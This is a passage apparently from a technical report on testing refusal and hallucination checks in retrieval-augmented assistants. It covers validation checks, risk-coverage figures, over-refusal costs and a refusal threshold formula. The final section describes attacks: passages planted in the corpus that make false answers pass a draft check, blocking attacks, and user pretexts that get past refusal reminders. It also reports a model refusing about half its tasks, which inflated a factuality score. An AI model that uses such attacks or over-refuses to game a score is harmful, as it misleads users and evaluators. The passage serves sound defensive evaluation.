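On 150 questions about American housing law, Barua and colleagues report 98.3% accuracy, and their validation check detected no hallucinations. When they removed the check, accuracy fell sharply, although the search was just as good. Only 27 of the questions were unanswerable, so even if the system had refused all 27, the 95% lower limit on its refusal rate would be about 88%. They also found refusals harder to get right on privacy policies and contracts than on housing law.

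The check is lenient, since a sentence passes on wording if just 10% of its words appear in the passage it cites. The claim that the company pays for unused leave at the normal daily rate would easily pass if it cited the paragraph on departing staff. The check can catch a claim with no basis in the passages, but it would probably let through the near-miss errors that matter most for the handbook.

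*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a check designed for those errors. A small trained model compares the draft answer with each passage. A second step combines the results and decides whether the passages together support the answer, contradict it or are insufficient. The system sends the answer only if it is supported and its score exceeds a threshold. The test included near-miss passages and passages with one necessary fact removed.

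They report risk, the share of the system's answers that lack support, at a fixed coverage, the share of all questions it answers. Their figures imply that about a third of the test items had sufficient evidence, which makes it possible to estimate the two rates a tester would want:

| Coverage | Risk | Refused when it should (estimate) | Over-refusal (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.4% | 93% | 25% |
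| 50% | 36.0% | 73% | 4% |
| 70% | 54.6% | 43% | 5% |

At 30% coverage, a simpler check that averaged the passages' scores had a risk of 25.9%. At 70% coverage, the two methods did about equally badly, but no method could have done well. If only a third of the items can be answered and a system answers 70% of them, more than half of its answers must be unsupported.

Qiu and colleagues' check beat GPT-4o on their own test but did worse than GPT-4o on more natural replies. On HaluBench, a collection of answers with labelled hallucinations, the check scored 0.33 out of 1 for finding unsafe answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.74.

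Checks also slow replies and can block correct answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, estimates that drafting and then verifying roughly doubles the time to generate a reply. Chauhan added a check that compared each answer with its cited text, but calculated that enforcing it would lower multiple-choice accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%. All his questions had answers and a blank scored the same as an error, so refusing could never improve the score, but many of the answers the check would have blocked were correct. Retrieved text can also affect the check itself. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding passages changed the verdicts of filters for harmful requests in 3% to 24% of cases.

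### Reporting both errors

Some published scores rise when an assistant refuses too much. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, trained a model only on claims it could already recall, then asked it for 500 short biographies without giving it any documents. It refused 252 of them, compared with 4 after ordinary training. Its factuality score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but this score treats every refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused all 500 would get 100. Counting only the claims the model made, the supported share rose less, from 36.0% to 56.2%, and the number of supported claims fell by about half. Becker and colleagues point this out and describe the result as a more conservative policy.

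A tester should therefore report the worst-case refusal rate beside the over-refusal rate. With answerable controls in every condition, the tester can give the highest over-refusal rate as well as the rate for plain questions. A company would learn much more from "refuses at least 85% of unanswerable questions and at most 8% of answerable ones in every tested condition" than from the 85% alone. Lei and colleagues measured the effect of their reminders on ordinary in-job questions but not on in-job questions wrapped in long scenarios. If an assistant had become more likely to refuse questions because they came in scenarios, most of its over-refusals would be on those wrapped questions.

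Existing products differ widely in how they balance the two errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) asked each of several commercial systems 54 questions that its document collection did not cover. Google's Gemini answered 53, OpenAI's system 12 and CustomGPT.ai's 9. The paper attributes the difference to policy, not to a defect.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose a detector or draft checker estimates the probability $p$ that the evidence supports an answer. If an unsupported answer costs $C_F$ and an over-refusal costs $C_O$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$ and refusing has an expected cost of $p\,C_O$. The assistant should answer when

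$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_O}$$

If a made-up leave policy does five times as much harm as a needless refusal, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. If it does 20 times as much harm, the threshold is about 95%.

A company without reliable probabilities can compare a few settings directly. Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions a month, and the handbook answers 900 of them. The table gives the total penalty for each setting, counting each over-refusal as 1. All the figures are invented.

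| Setting | Unsupported answers | Over-refusals | Cost if an unsupported answer counts as 5 | Cost if it counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 | 18 | 218 | 818 |
| Medium | 15 | 72 | 147 | 372 |
| Strict | 3 | 270 | 285 | 330 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The medium setting does the least total harm if an unsupported answer is 5 times as harmful as an over-refusal, and the strict setting does the least if it is 20 times as harmful. Refusing everything would do the least harm only if an unsupported answer were more than 210 times as harmful as an over-refusal. A company in that position should probably not deploy the assistant for those questions.

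Over-refusals also do less harm when a person can step in. *RAGScope* (2026) proposes scoring the risk of each draft and sending the risky ones to a reviewer or a stronger checker. The handbook assistant could similarly pass doubtful questions to the personnel office, if the office has time to answer them.

This calculation uses the ordinary mix of questions, so it doesn't guarantee a good worst case. If the assistant can search salary records, the company may prefer to set a minimum worst-case refusal rate first, then pick the setting that meets it with the least over-refusal. The tester should choose the threshold using one set of questions and measure both rates on another.

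The threshold may also need to change with the model. Chandradevan and colleagues set theirs using Qwen3-8B's searches, aiming for at most 5% false refusals. When Haiku 4.5 used the same tool with the detector based on BM25 scores, the tool falsely refused 13.6% of answerable questions from Natural Questions and 12.3% from HotpotQA. Pretexts and planted passages could also shift the scores. A planted page that states a false rule would raise $p$ regardless of where the company had set the threshold.

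### Attackers who adapt

Of the measures above, only the policy reminder in TACT-Bench and the privacy prompt in PrivacyBench were tested against an attacker who could respond to a refusal, and neither test used unanswerable questions. Among the other tests, Lei and colleagues came closest to such an attacker. They tested their reminders on questions reworded for each agent, but they wrote the rewordings before adding the reminders. An attacker who knows that a reminder follows every message could write the message with that in mind. The reported gains also don't cover conversations in which the assistant has already failed once, and refusals in OffTopicEval collapsed in those conversations.

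The tests described here didn't try even a fixed list of user pretexts against search tools that can refuse, Abstain-R1 or the two draft checks. The tools and checks may well do better than the reminders, because software can enforce their decisions and doesn't have to show them the user's story. But they are vulnerable to false passages planted in the corpus. Qiu and colleagues tested answers that contradict genuine passages. A false answer based on a planted passage agrees with the evidence, so the draft check would approve it.

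An attacker can also exploit strict checks by planting documents that push good answers below the threshold, as in the blocking attacks described earlier.

To test a measure properly, evaluators should give an attacker the same number of turns against the assistant with and without the measure, and let the attacker change tactics in both cases. If the measure raises the refusal rate on the fixed list of pretexts but not against this attacker, it probably works only on the pretexts its designers had in mind.
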